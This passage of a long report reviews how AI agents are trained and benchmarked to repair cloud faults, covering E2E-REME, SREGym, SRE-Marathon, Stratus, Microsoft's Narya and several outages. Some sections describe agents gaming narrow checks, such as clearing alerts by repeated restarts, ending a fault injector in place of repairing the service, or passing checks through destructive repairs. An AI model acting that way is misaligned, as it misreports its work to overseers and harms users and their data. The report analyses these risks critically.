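The weight on brevity can also make the reward favour a quick guess over a more reliable investigation. On the same assumption about the components, a long investigation that always finds a working repair earns 1.2, while a quick guess that works with probability p earns 0.2 + 1.5p on average. The guess earns more whenever p is above two-thirds, so it can fail three times in ten and still have the higher average reward.

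The third stage takes place after deployment. If the model's repair fails on a live system, an engineer writes a playbook that works. Training then uses *direct preference optimization*, which needs only the information that one answer is better than another. Its loss is

−log σ(β[Δ(a⁺) − Δ(a⁻)]),

where a⁺ is the engineer's playbook, a⁻ is the failed one, and Δ is the change in a playbook's log probability since the start of this stage. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply training separates the two playbooks. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the engineer's playbook and halving that of the failed one raises σ from 0.5 to 0.8.

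This stage can learn only from detected failures. If a repair clears the alarm but damages another service, no engineer writes a better playbook for comparison. When an engineer does write one, they start from a system that the failed repair may have changed, so some steps in the preferred playbook may only clean up after the first attempt.

### What the training achieved

MicroRemed uses seven types of fault: overloaded processors, exhausted memory, saturated disks, lost packets, delayed packets, failed pods (running copies of a service) and wrong configurations. It injects them, alone or in combination, into Train Ticket, Online Boutique (a demonstration shop) and Simple-Micro (a small system the researchers built). It has 23 easy cases, 49 medium and 80 hard.

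Zhang and colleagues compared E2E-REME with nine larger general-purpose models, which used the same procedure of querying, repairing and retrying but had no training on the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of faults repaired. The comparison column shows the best result among the nine in each test.

| System and difficulty | Best of the nine | E2E-REME |
|---|---|---|
| Train Ticket, easy | 47.8 | 82.6 |
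| Train Ticket, medium | 34.7 | 77.8 |
| Train Ticket, hard | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Online Boutique, easy | 43.5 | 95.7 |
| Online Boutique, medium | 43.8 | 89.8 |
| Online Boutique, hard | 39.5 | 78.8 |
| Simple-Micro, easy | 47.8 | 91.3 |
| Simple-Micro, medium | 44.9 | 87.5 |
| Simple-Micro, hard | 43.8 | 72.2 |

The paper claims an average lead of 49.3 percentage points over Qwen3-Plus, the strongest of the nine overall, but its published results give 44.0, which is still large. The discrepancy comes from Train Ticket, where the paper claims a lead of 56.5 points and its results show 40.5.

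Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on simulated incidents. On the hard cases in Online Boutique, the original small model repaired 15.6 percent of faults. Training on the teacher's examples raised this to 22.5 percent, simulated incidents to 69.6 percent and feedback from real repairs to 78.8 percent. The gain from real repairs is the least certain, as they added two successes on the easy cases (from 20 to 22) and two on the medium ones (from 42 to 44). Zhang and colleagues say that the real repairs involved different services and types of fault from this test, which may explain the modest gain.

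Training also cut the time for a successful repair on Online Boutique from more than five minutes to about 40 seconds. In the two systems for which the paper gives figures, E2E-REME used less text per repair than any of the nine models. A reward for brevity should have this effect, but the figures don't show whether the model now investigates too little.

The comparison favours E2E-REME because it was trained on the benchmark used for the test. The paper describes no fault types or applications held out from the first two stages. The results therefore show that a small model can become good at a known set of repairs, but they are weaker evidence that it would handle an unfamiliar fault better than a large model.

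A trial on three production services is some evidence that the skill transfers. Engineers recorded repair times that were 81, 80 and 76 percent shorter with E2E-REME than without it, and 74, 61 and 57 percent shorter with an existing playbook generator. However, the paper doesn't report how many incidents there were or how the engineers obtained both times for the same incident. If they repaired the same fault twice, the second repair would be quicker anyway. The trial also didn't measure whether the repairs caused other harm.

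### One metric per fault

MicroRemed's check covers only the fault that the benchmark injected. If the fault was an overloaded processor in service A, the check measures only A's processor use. Zhang and colleagues say that this gives 100 percent accuracy, which may be true for the processor, but the check would miss damage to any of Train Ticket's 40 other services.

The table applies the same rule to other faults, with invented playbooks.

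| Injected fault in service A | Repair that could pass | Damage outside the check |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded processor | Block most requests to A | Users get no answer |
| Exhausted memory | Restart A without saving its work | Unfinished orders disappear |
| Delayed packets | Move A to the payment service's host | Payments slow down |
| Failed pod | Delete A's stored data so that it starts cleanly | Customer records are gone |
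| Wrong configuration | Correct the setting and remove a password requirement | Strangers can reach the database |

The penalty for unsafe operations would prevent some of these repairs if its rules covered them. A rule against deleting data is easy to write, but a rule against moving a service to a busy host is harder because the same command is harmless when the host is quiet. If the rules don't cover the damage, a harmful repair gets the same reward as a harmless one, and GRPO reinforces both.

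A model can also game such a narrow check more easily. Clark and colleagues report that repeated restarts can clear some alerts in ITBench without fixing the defect. The E2E-REME paper doesn't report any cheating by its model, but an operator still can't treat a pass on a narrow check as proof of a repair.

Clark and colleagues hide SREGym's fault injector behind a proxy so agents can't turn it off. They also criticize MicroRemed for taking all its faults from Chaos Mesh, a tool that creates symptoms such as dropped packets, and argue that the only way to repair such a fault is to stop the tool. This criticism doesn't apply to MicroRemed's configuration errors, which it creates by changing real settings. But it is serious for the other faults, because a model may be learning to end an injection rather than repair a service.

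### Rewards learned from ranked investigations

E2E-REME uses hand-chosen weights in its reward. Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, instead learned a reward from rankings. Their agent decides which part of a system to investigate next, but it only diagnoses problems and does not repair them.

They collected 819 investigations of 12 incidents from ITBench. Another language model scored each investigation by comparing its conclusions with the true cause and the path by which the failure spread. Yang and colleagues used the scores only to rank investigations. They then trained a neural network to give each step a reward, so that better investigations had higher totals. If two investigations have total rewards Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network's predicted probability that j is the better one is

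exp(Rⱼ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)].

If the totals are 1 and 3, this probability is 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the actual rankings as probable as possible. The method can therefore use failed investigations, as long as some are better than others.

Conservative Q-learning, the offline method described earlier, then learned a policy from these rewards. The policy suggests places to look, removes unpromising ones from the queue or changes their order, without changing the language model. Training such a small policy takes far less data than retraining a language model.

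Yang and colleagues tested the agent on six other incidents, investigating each 15 times. The learned policy improved diagnosis, and the improvement was statistically significant for two of the three ways of describing the system to the policy. Policies that imitated past investigations, or that learned only from whether the final diagnosis was right, did little better than the original agent. This suggests that rewards for intermediate steps help, though the test covered only six incidents.

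The main score counts an incident as solved if any of three attempts finds the cause. An agent that is right on 40 percent of attempts would score 78 percent. That may be acceptable for diagnosis, where an engineer can discard two wrong answers, but wrong repair attempts also change the system. A learned reward for repairs would therefore need rankings that penalize damage done during the attempts, and someone would have to detect that damage first.

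Other language models have learned incident response from examples alone. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent trained on 50,000 question-and-answer pairs to assess how far a network has recovered. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* combines training on examples with planning. Average recovery time in its tests was 13 with both, 25 without the training and 21 without the planning. The paper contrasts its method with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy (*OpsAgent*, 2025) and that needed 10 to 20 minutes of extra training for each incident.

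### Undoing a failed repair

On a test system, researchers can reset everything after a bad repair. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a limited version of this for live systems. Their agent, Stratus, uses existing language models without further training. It records the state of the system before a repair, executes up to 20 commands and then measures the severity of the incident:

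severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy nodes,

where the weights are positive. If severity is no higher than before, Stratus keeps the changes. If it is higher, or if the whole system has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses them in the opposite order.

In one of the paper's examples, Stratus shuts a service down, updates it and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 during the update and ends at 11, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, the update installs a faulty version and severity reaches 30, so Stratus restores the original state, which returns severity to 15. Judging each command separately would have stopped the first repair halfway through. But when a repair fails, users experience the higher severity until the undo is complete.

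Chen and colleagues prove that severity after each completed or reversed repair never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nothing else changes the system. Stratus therefore rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when applications hold their own state or interact with the outside world. For example, restoring a configuration can't cancel a customer's duplicate payment.

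The assumption that nothing else changes is also unrealistic during an outage. If a repair lowers severity by 4 while the original fault spreads and raises it by 5, Stratus would undo the repair even though it helped. Stratus could also keep a harmful repair if a drop in traffic lowered severity at the same time. The severity formula also misses any damage that doesn't cause an alert, break a service agreement or make a node unhealthy.

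Even so, undoing and retrying appears to help. Chen and colleagues report that Stratus solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench. On SREGym's 90 problems, Stratus with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate, 78.5 percent. Clark and colleagues attribute this result to undoing and retrying. Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, reached 75.6 percent.

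Clark and colleagues then added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that crashed and recovered without help. Stratus fell to 61.1 percent, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3 percent. Stratus may have done worse because the disturbances raised the measured severity and made it undo good repairs, though the experiment didn't test this.

These agents often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. Depending on the agent and the disturbances, between 22 and 62 percent of repairs succeeded after a wrong diagnosis. Some agents applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and others revised their diagnosis when the fault persisted. They did much worse on faults below the application. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the errors to the application in every run and never proposed examining the disk.

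### Sixty faults in ninety minutes

SREGym and MicroRemed reset the system between incidents. *SRE-Marathon* keeps it running while about 60 faults arrive over an hour, and then for 30 minutes without new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and gives it up to 110 seconds to read alerts, report incidents and make repairs. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

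For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, another third for also finding its cause, and the last third for then repairing it. The benchmark reports the average on a scale of 0 to 100. Any attempt at a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, halves the score for the whole run.

It also measures intervention risk:

risk = (out-of-scope actions + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts).

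An action is out of scope if it affects services outside the incident the agent cited as its reason for acting. An agent that executes ten actions, two of them out of scope, and attempts one forbidden operation has a risk of 3/11, or 0.27.

The table shows five of the ten methods. Its language-model agents use Kimi K2.5. User impact is the amount of traffic with errors or long delays, as a percentage of the amount when nobody intervened.

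| Method | Causes found | Faults repaired | Risk | User impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent (rules group alerts, a model plans repairs) | 49.1% | 1.7% | 0.014 | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook without a language model | 36.4% | 2.4% | 0.028 | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT (keeps notes between calls) | 0% | 0% | No actions | 92.8% | 25.6 |
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and actions) | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.217 | 86.9% | 25.4 |
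| RAG (makes one plan from retrieved data) | 39.8% | 0% | 0.015 | 150.5% | 23.5 |

The best score was 41.3, and no method repaired more than 2.4 percent of faults in time. The time limit explains part of these results. In shorter runs with five faults that stayed until the end, ReAct repaired half. These runs also differed in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of a heavier load. The study's two language models were not among the strongest available, and stronger ones may do better.

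An agent with low intervention risk can still make service worse for users. RAG had a risk of 0.015, yet users experienced 50 percent more bad service than with no intervention. A harmful restart doesn't raise the risk score if it affects the right service, and an agent can lower its score by making needless restarts. If the agent in the example above made ten more restarts within scope, its risk would fall from 0.27 to 3/21, or 0.14.

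The user-impact figures are also noisy. ORBIT took no actions, so its impact should have been 100 percent, but it was 92.8 percent. ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three schedules of faults for the same application, so the gap between Keep-agent and the runbook might change with another schedule.

### When the agent can call an engineer

Of these systems, only E2E-REME learned to write repairs from their outcomes. The others had prompts, examples or a separate policy to guide them. None of the tests measures whether an agent calls a person at the right time.

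| Agents | Training | Can they call a person? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E-REME | Examples, then results of repairs | After a failed repair on a live system | No credit in MicroRemed |
| Agents of Yang and colleagues | A learned policy guides an unchanged model | Not part of the diagnosis test | None |
| Stratus, Claude Code and Codex in SREGym | None for this task | No tool for it | An unrepaired fault is a failure |
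| Agents in *SRE-Marathon* | None for this task | No tool for it | Credit for diagnosis, none for a handover |

*SRE-Marathon*'s scoring comes closest to valuing a handover to an engineer. An agent that found every cause and left every repair to an engineer would score 66.7, well above the best result of 41.3. But no engineer receives the agents' reports, so the benchmark can't show whether the reports would shorten an outage or how many interruptions they would cause.

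E2E-REME's reward gives the model no credit for calling a person before it attempts a repair. A valid playbook that fails still earns about 0.2, however much damage it does within the rules. If a handover earned h points, escalating would have the higher expected reward only when the chance of a successful short repair was below (h − 0.2)/1.5, again assuming that each component runs from 0 to 1. For a threshold of 50 percent, h would have to be 0.95. Even then, the threshold would be the same whether a failed repair would waste a minute or wipe a disk, unless the reward also included the damage from failure.

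## Evidence from production: systems that learned on a live cloud

Microsoft's Narya is the best-documented case of a system that learns repairs in production. In June 2019, Microsoft began letting it try different repairs on the servers that run Azure customers' virtual machines. No one could reset those servers after a bad choice, but the faults were real, occurred at their natural rate, and included ones that nobody would have thought to inject in a test.

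### Acting before the failure

Narya acts on hosts that still work but seem likely to fail. According to Levy and colleagues, 51 hand-written rules flag clear warning signs, such as two internal processor errors within 30 days. A statistical model uses a wider range of signals to flag any host with an estimated chance of at least 50 percent of failing within a week.

These predictions had a precision of 79.5 percent, meaning that about four in five flagged hosts had the suspected fault. Recall was 50.7 percent, so Narya missed about half of the failures it was meant to predict. Precision is hard to measure because a successful repair prevents the failure that would have confirmed the prediction. Levy and colleagues therefore counted a prediction as correct if the host failed from the suspected fault, or if Narya dealt with the host in time and a later diagnosis confirmed the fault.

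The model gave a median warning of 2.44 days, which gives Narya time for live migration, where a running virtual machine is copied to another host with only a short pause. Microsoft's *Improving Azure virtual machine resiliency with predictive ML and live migration* describes a case in which five virtual machines paused for 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. Some virtual machines can't be moved this way, and some attempts fail. Narya successfully migrated an average of 5.57 virtual machines per flagged host, but only 3 when the warning was shorter.

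Before Narya, Azure treated every flagged host the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the host, migrated the existing ones it could, and waited seven days for customers to shut down the others. It then moved any that remained by force and sent the host for diagnosis. In *Advancing failure prediction and mitigation*, Jeffrey He points out that a host with a damaged disk may fail before the seven days are up, and that a forced move interrupts customers unnecessarily if the prediction was wrong.

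Narya chooses from several packages of steps instead.

| Package | What happens to the host |
|---|---|
| No action | It carries on as before |
| Avoid | It gets new virtual machines only if there is no better place for them, then returns to normal use |
| Block, migrate, return | It gets no new virtual machines, those that can migrate leave, and it returns to normal use after a set time |
| Block, soft reboot | Its operating system restarts while the virtual machines stay in memory |
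| Block, migrate, investigate | Those that can migrate leave, the rest move by force, and the host shuts down for diagnosis |

Levy and colleagues call the last step of the last package "Human Investigate". Narya therefore compares handing a host over to people with its other options and evaluates it in the same way. Engineers defined the packages in advance because a program that combined steps freely could have done a lot of harm.

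### Random assignment

Narya first used A/B tests. For each type of predicted fault, it assigned each host to one of two or more packages with equal probability and counted the interruptions that followed, including those on hosts that received migrated virtual machines. Otherwise, Narya could have lowered the count by moving virtual machines to hosts that were also about to fail.

As in the live test of *Deoxys*, each host stayed in the same group throughout, even if Narya flagged it again. Once one package was significantly better than the others, Narya used it for every host with that fault. If interruptions later rose, it ran a new test.

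An example from He shows why a comparison group is necessary. Narya flagged a host with disk trouble one evening and live-migrated nine virtual machines. The host failed the next evening, and the 15 virtual machines still on it rebooted. Narya recorded a cost of 15 for that package, which looks worse than a false alarm with a recorded cost of zero. The record omits the nine reboots that the package prevented, which can be detected only by comparing results with those from similar hosts under another package.

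### One update of Thompson sampling

An A/B test with two packages gives half of the hosts the worse one until the test ends, however bad it looks in the meantime. To reduce this waste, Levy and colleagues added Thompson sampling, which shifts hosts towards the better package as results come in. For each package, Narya represents its uncertainty about θ, the average number of interruptions per host, by a Gamma distribution:

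θ ~ Gamma(1 + Σ wᵢcᵢ, 1 + Σ wᵢ),

where cᵢ is the number of interruptions after the ith use of the package and wᵢ is the weight of that observation, which is 1 when it is new. The mean of the distribution is the first number divided by the second, so a package that Narya has never tried starts with a mean of 1.

Suppose Narya has tried package A on four hosts, with two interruptions in total, and package B on four hosts, with six. The distribution for A is Gamma(3, 5), with a mean of 0.6, and the distribution for B is Gamma(7, 5), with a mean of 1.4. Narya can draw a random value from each distribution and use the package with the lower value on the next host. It would still choose B about 9 percent of the time.

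Now suppose A's next host crashes with 17 virtual machines on it. A's distribution becomes Gamma(20, 6), with a mean of 3.3, and the chance of choosing A falls from 91 percent to less than 2 percent. The formula suits interruptions that happen independently, but a crash interrupts every virtual machine on the host at once, so Narya's distributions can become far too narrow after a few observations. This is one reason Narya needs safeguards.

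Because software and hardware change, Narya reduces the weight of each observation by 1 percent per time step. After 69 steps the weight is about half, so without new data A's original distribution would go from Gamma(3, 5) to Gamma(2, 3) and B's from Gamma(7, 5) to Gamma(4, 3). The chance of choosing B would rise from 9 to 19 percent. Discounting old observations therefore makes Narya explore more, which is useful if B has improved.

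How quickly the weight decays depends on the length of a step. Levy and colleagues say the weight is close to zero after three months. That is right for the six-hour steps in their simulations, which leave about 3 percent of it, but daily steps would leave about 40 percent.

### Waiting for the result

A restart usually works or fails within minutes, but the full effect of a package that blocks a host for a week takes more than a week to appear. Narya waits 10 to 30 days before it measures the outcome. For example, if it avoids a host for 15 days and then returns it to normal use, it needs the remaining 15 days of the month to observe whether the host fails.

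Narya starts counting interruptions when it chooses a package, even if the steps begin later. Suppose two packages are equally good, but one starts at once and the other two days later, and unrelated faults interrupt each host once in those two days. If the count started with the action, it would leave out that interruption for the slower package, making that package look better. When another rule overrides a package before it finishes, Narya still keeps the result with the original decision, because dropping such cases could leave two groups of hosts that are no longer alike.

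Levy and colleagues compared three ways of collecting results across several experiments. Waiting for the full window improved the interruption rate by 8.50 percent on average, and updating the result every day improved it by 8.45 percent. Counting interruptions only on the day the action finished improved it by just 7.12 percent, because this method misses slow effects and exaggerates chance events close to the action. They had expected daily updates to do slightly better than waiting, and suggest that partial results skewed the learning when interruptions were spread unevenly over the window. The difference of 0.05 points is too small to decide between the two methods, and daily updates react sooner when the system changes.

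### How many interruptions it prevented

In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26.2 percent compared with the old fixed plan. If engineers had known the best package for every fault from the start, the estimated reduction would have been 35.4 percent. Narya therefore achieved about three-quarters of the reduction possible with its packages. The 35.4 percent may be a little high, because the package that does best in a test is often partly lucky.

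Both percentages cover only interruptions from the hardware-related host failures that Narya targets, so Azure's total interruptions fell by a smaller percentage. Both are also projections, since Levy and colleagues measured what happened to hosts under each package, including the old plan, and scaled the differences up to all of Azure.

Such a projection depends on what the engineers would otherwise have done. Narya's estimated monthly savings were mostly between 20 and 40 percent, but they jumped in July 2020 after a firmware update caused one rule to flag many healthy hosts. The old plan would have handled those hosts badly. Levy and colleagues thought the engineers would probably have corrected the plan, so they also published a lower estimate that assumed this correction.

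The A/B tests took between 12 and 140 days to produce a winner, with a median of 29.5 days. Two showed no clear difference, and three were still running. In simulations based on production data, Thompson sampling settled on the best package in about 50 six-hour steps, or 12 to 13 days, compared with 31 days for A/B testing. Using inverse propensity weighting on real results from February and March 2020, Levy and colleagues estimated that Thompson sampling would have led to 14.4 percent fewer interruptions than the A/B tests then running.

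Individual tests often contradicted the engineers' expectations. One test covered a disk controller error. About 85 percent of hosts that reported this error without any other warning failed within seven days, so blocking and migrating looked much better than doing nothing. But early results showed little benefit, because many hosts failed too soon or had disks too damaged for migration. The improvement for that fault, about 28 percent, became significant only after the full 140 days.

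Engineers then tried the soft reboot, which had done well in a few tests outside production. Narya attempted it on 51 hosts, and it failed every time because the hosts did not pass the checks required beforehand. If the true success rate were 6 percent, 51 failures in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time.

In another test, on storage timeouts, doing nothing seemed slightly better than blocking and migrating at first, from January 2020. In late March the order reversed, and engineers handed the decision to Thompson sampling, which shifted from doing nothing to blocking and migrating. Levy and colleagues report that this avoided between 3.7 and 13.9 percent of interruptions, depending on which fixed choice they compared it with. They don't know what changed in Azure. Doing nothing had never been significantly better, so part of the apparent reversal may have been chance.

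### What customers pay for exploration

Whenever Narya tries a package that turns out to be worse, customers suffer the extra interruptions. If package A really causes 0.6 interruptions per host and package B causes 1.4, splitting 1,000 hosts equally causes 400 more interruptions than using A throughout. Giving B only 5 percent of the hosts causes 40 more.

Azure also tested an alternative plan for another storage fault, called a Blobcache error. The old plan ended by forcing the remaining virtual machines off the host and sending the host for diagnosis, while the alternative returned it to normal use. During the test, half of the hosts still got the old plan, and interruptions from this fault fell by 25.2 percent compared with using only the old plan. After Azure adopted the alternative for every host, they fell by 50.3 percent, so the test lost about half of the possible benefit while it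 ran.

The result makes sense if we compare how many virtual machines each ending interrupts. Suppose k virtual machines remain after the waiting period. A forced move interrupts all k. If the host instead returns to use, it receives n new ones, and all k + n go down if it fails. The forced move causes fewer interruptions on average only if the chance of failure is greater than k/(k + n). With 4 remaining and 12 new ones, that threshold is 25 percent. A host that has run for a week after a false alarm may well have a lower chance of failure, in which case calling in the technicians causes more interruptions on average than leaving the host alone.

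### Safeguards

Narya's engineers limited exploration in several ways.

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid certain actions for certain faults | Trying a repair that engineers already know to be harmful |
| Thompson sampling needs a minimum amount of data | Choosing on the strength of the first few hosts |
| Every allowed package keeps a minimum probability | Failing to notice when a rejected package becomes the best |
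| A package's probability can have an upper limit | Sending nearly every host to one package after a costly accident with another |
| Rate limits apply to repairs | Taking too many hosts out of use, or causing one failure after another |
| Narya returns to the A/B test's probabilities if the model lacks data or can't be reached | Leaving a host without a decision, or relying on a half-trained model |

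Levy and colleagues found that a minimum exploration rate of 10 percent worked best for faults with fewer than 100 flagged hosts a day, and 5 percent for more common faults. In the storage-timeout case, Thompson sampling could not have changed its choice without this minimum. In April 2020, a series of linked failures caused 106 interruptions on one host in the no-action group. The probability of choosing no action dropped sharply, but Narya kept trying it.

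They also simulated the disk-controller test without safeguards. Thompson sampling settled on a single package in 27 percent of the runs, and in 19 percent of those it settled on the soft reboot, the worst one. It therefore settled on the worst package in about one run in twenty, a substantial risk for a system that makes the same kind of decision for many faults.

None of these limits helps with harm that the system doesn't measure. Levy and colleagues ran into this problem and responded by monitoring customers' support tickets. Outdated prediction rules also suddenly flagged many hosts, so they built a detector for such surges and paused the faulty rules. People still review experiment results and update the system, which Levy and colleagues consider necessary because their measure of customer harm is incomplete.

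### Is it acceptable to experiment on customers?

The ethical objection is that customers who bought a service became subjects in an experiment. Levy and colleagues do not discuss whether customers agreed to this or could opt out. The harm also falls unevenly, since a host keeps the same package throughout a test and customers on an unlucky host may get the worse treatment each time the fault returns. Narya's cost metric weights all interruptions equally, so interrupting a hospital's database counts no more than interrupting a test machine.

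Levy and colleagues reply that a fixed plan also harms customers, but nobody sees the harm. If every host gets the same treatment, engineers can't find out what another treatment would have done. They give the example of a rule that treats a drop in processor speed as a sign of failure. If an update later slows processors on purpose to save energy, the rule starts moving virtual machines off healthy hosts. They also say engineers are tempted to change a plan after one customer complains, then change it back after another does, without learning which version causes fewer interruptions.

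The Blobcache test is good evidence for this argument. Before the test, every customer affected by that fault got the treatment that caused about twice as many interruptions. During the test only half of them got it, and later customers avoided it. But the argument justifies testing only when engineers don't know which treatment is better, and it doesn't explain why they couldn't tell customers. The argument is also easier to accept when the worst likely result is a reboot. A test that risked deleting someone's only copy of their data would need a much stronger defence, though reimaging, which could carry that risk, is not among Narya's main actions.

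In slides from a 2020 conference, published by the computing association USENIX, the Google engineer Underwood raised three practical objections to machine learning for operations: it often lacks enough good labelled data, reinforcement learning needs clear rules, and simple heuristics often do about as well for much less effort. Narya avoids the first two problems because Azure repeats the same few decisions very often and can count the interruptions. Few operators have that advantage. If a company flagged hosts at a hundredth of Azure's rate, a test that took Azure 29.5 days would take about eight years, and the hardware would have changed by then. Such a company might do better to test one or two common decisions and keep fixed rules for the rest.

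Narya improved on the old heuristic plan by 26.2 percent, even though engineers had tuned that plan for years. However, some of the improvement came from having more packages to choose from, and some from the A/B tests, which engineers could have run by hand before writing the winners into a fixed plan. The part due to Thompson sampling is the 14.4 percent improvement over A/B testing, which was estimated from recorded data.

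### Microsoft's later systems

Narya predicts failures before it chooses actions, and it loses some information between the two steps. For example, a host with a 30 percent chance of failing falls below the model's cutoff, so Narya does nothing, even if all the host's virtual machines could migrate with a one-second pause.

*NENYA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for Microsoft 365's databases that joins the two steps. A single learner chooses an action directly from the state of a database, and its reward combines failures with the cost of preventing them. Most databases need no action, so a first stage filters out the healthy ones. Without this filter, if 1,000 databases in a million needed help, a learner that wrongly acted on 1 percent of the others would carry out about 10,000 needless repairs.

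According to Wang and colleagues, NENYA reduced failures and repair costs compared with existing practice in offline and live experiments, and Microsoft put it into use. Engineers can check Narya's predictions and its choice of package separately, but NENYA's single learner makes it harder to tell whether a needless repair came from a wrong prediction or a badly weighted cost. The second stage also gets no experience with the databases that the first-stage filter dismisses, so the rest of the system may not detect the filter's mistakes.

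A larger system that builds on Narya began operating in Azure in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, report a further cut of more than 36 percent in total reboots. The system adds contextual bandits, which take each host's characteristics into account. Narya learned separately for each combination of fault and hardware type, so 20 faults on five types of hardware would need 100 sets of results. A contextual bandit can apply what it learns about one combination to similar ones.

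Under the new system, if a virtual machine can't migrate while running, Azure also tells the customer to redeploy it to another host by a certain time, with up to seven days' notice. Redeploying still interrupts the virtual machine, but the customer can do it at a quiet hour. This partly answers the ethical objection to Narya, because customers learn that their host is at risk and have some control over what happens, though they don't learn which treatments Azure is comparing.

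We can't attribute the 36 percent to better learning, because the system also covers more kinds of hardware and software faults, sends these notices, and has spare parts ready before a faulty host leaves service. Ozturk and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the figure or whether it includes reboots that customers did themselves after a notice. We also can't combine the figure with Narya's 26.2 percent, which covers only certain hardware failures.

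### Other companies

Most published accounts from outside Microsoft describe systems that learned without experimenting on customers. Wen and colleagues' system at Google learns from past repairs and experts' labels, and had run for six months in more than 50 clusters of machines for AI work when they reported on it. Google's earlier attempts with simpler models did not beat the hand-written rules, which supports Underwood's point about heuristics. The new system succeeded partly because it used a map of how each machine's components connect and applied what it learned on one type of machine to another.

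That transfer reduces the need for exploration when new hardware arrives. According to Wen and colleagues, collecting enough data to train a good model from scratch for a new type of machine can take more than a year. Narya would have to learn about such machines by trying packages on them. Google's system starts with what it learned from older machines, although it may be wrong about faults that only the new ones have. If the model is unavailable, the hand-written rules take over. After a set number of failed repairs, the machine goes to an expert technician.

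Facebook's system, described in *Hardware remediation at scale*, similarly recommends repairs based on the text of past cases. Netflix has written about moving from rules to machine learning for automatic repairs in its data platform. None of these accounts covers live exploration in as much detail as Levy and colleagues do.

All of these systems also leave work for people. *Panacea*, which is deployed on millions of hosts, deals with failures that users notice but the usual monitoring misses. Its paper, *Orchestrating Cross-Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures*, argues that repairs limited to the host, such as reboots, leave most production problems for people to fix manually. Narya's packages act almost entirely on hosts, so a large fall in host-related interruptions may change little for an engineer who is mostly called about applications.

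The companies that built these systems also evaluated them. All but one of Narya's authors worked at Microsoft, and they published only relative figures because the interruption rate is confidential. Random assignment protects their comparisons from many errors, and they also published tests that went badly, such as the 51 failed soft reboots. But Microsoft chose which harms to count and which experiments to report. Customers can't check Narya's results by counting their own reboots, because they don't know which package their host received.

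## Evidence from outages and from the people on call

Companies' outage reports, which often give minute-by-minute accounts, are the best public evidence on the rare, large failures that averages like Narya's can hide. In the four outages below, automated repair or failover (moving work to a standby) added to the damage. All of this automation followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from the results of earlier repairs, so the cases show the hazards of letting software act on a live system, not those of reinforcement learning. They are also a biased sample, because companies rarely write reports about failovers that worked.

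### AWS, October 2025: an empty address and healthy servers removed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a database service called DynamoDB, on which many of its other services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly creates plans that list the load balancers to use, which spread requests across servers. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the newest plan into effect.

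Late on 19 October 2025, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had installed a much newer plan, and the slow one overwrote it. The faster Enactor then ran its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that was now in use. At 11:48 PM Pacific time, DynamoDB's main address in the region pointed to nothing. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from installing a new plan, so the automation couldn't repair the fault. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM.

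The outage then spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. Its management system holds a lease on each physical server and must renew it before it expires. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When the system tried to re-establish them all, the work took so long that attempts timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. New virtual machines could start again by 5:28 AM, but a backlog delayed their network settings.

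These delays made some health checks on AWS's load balancers fail because new machines had no network settings yet, even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were working. The health-check system took them out of service and put them back when the next check passed. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. If ten servers can each carry 12.5 percent of the traffic, the service can do without two of them, but removing a third causes errors even if all three work. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and at 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, which ended the extra connection errors.

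Another automatic repair failed because the "replace" rung of a repair ladder needs spare machines, and none were available. Redshift, a data analysis service, replaces servers whose credentials have expired. It began replacing them while EC2 could not supply new ones, which left some customers' clusters unavailable. AWS finished restoring these clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than a day after the DNS fault.

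AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing error and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, a safeguard similar to Autopilot's cap on repairs.

### GitHub, October 2018: 43 seconds and 24 hours

GitHub kept its main databases on the US East Coast and copies on the West Coast. A program called Orchestrator chose which server in each group was the primary, the one that accepts new data. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work cut the main East Coast data centre off from the network at 22:52 UTC. The Orchestrator instances elsewhere could still reach one another, so they agreed to make West Coast servers the primaries. The connection returned after 43 seconds.

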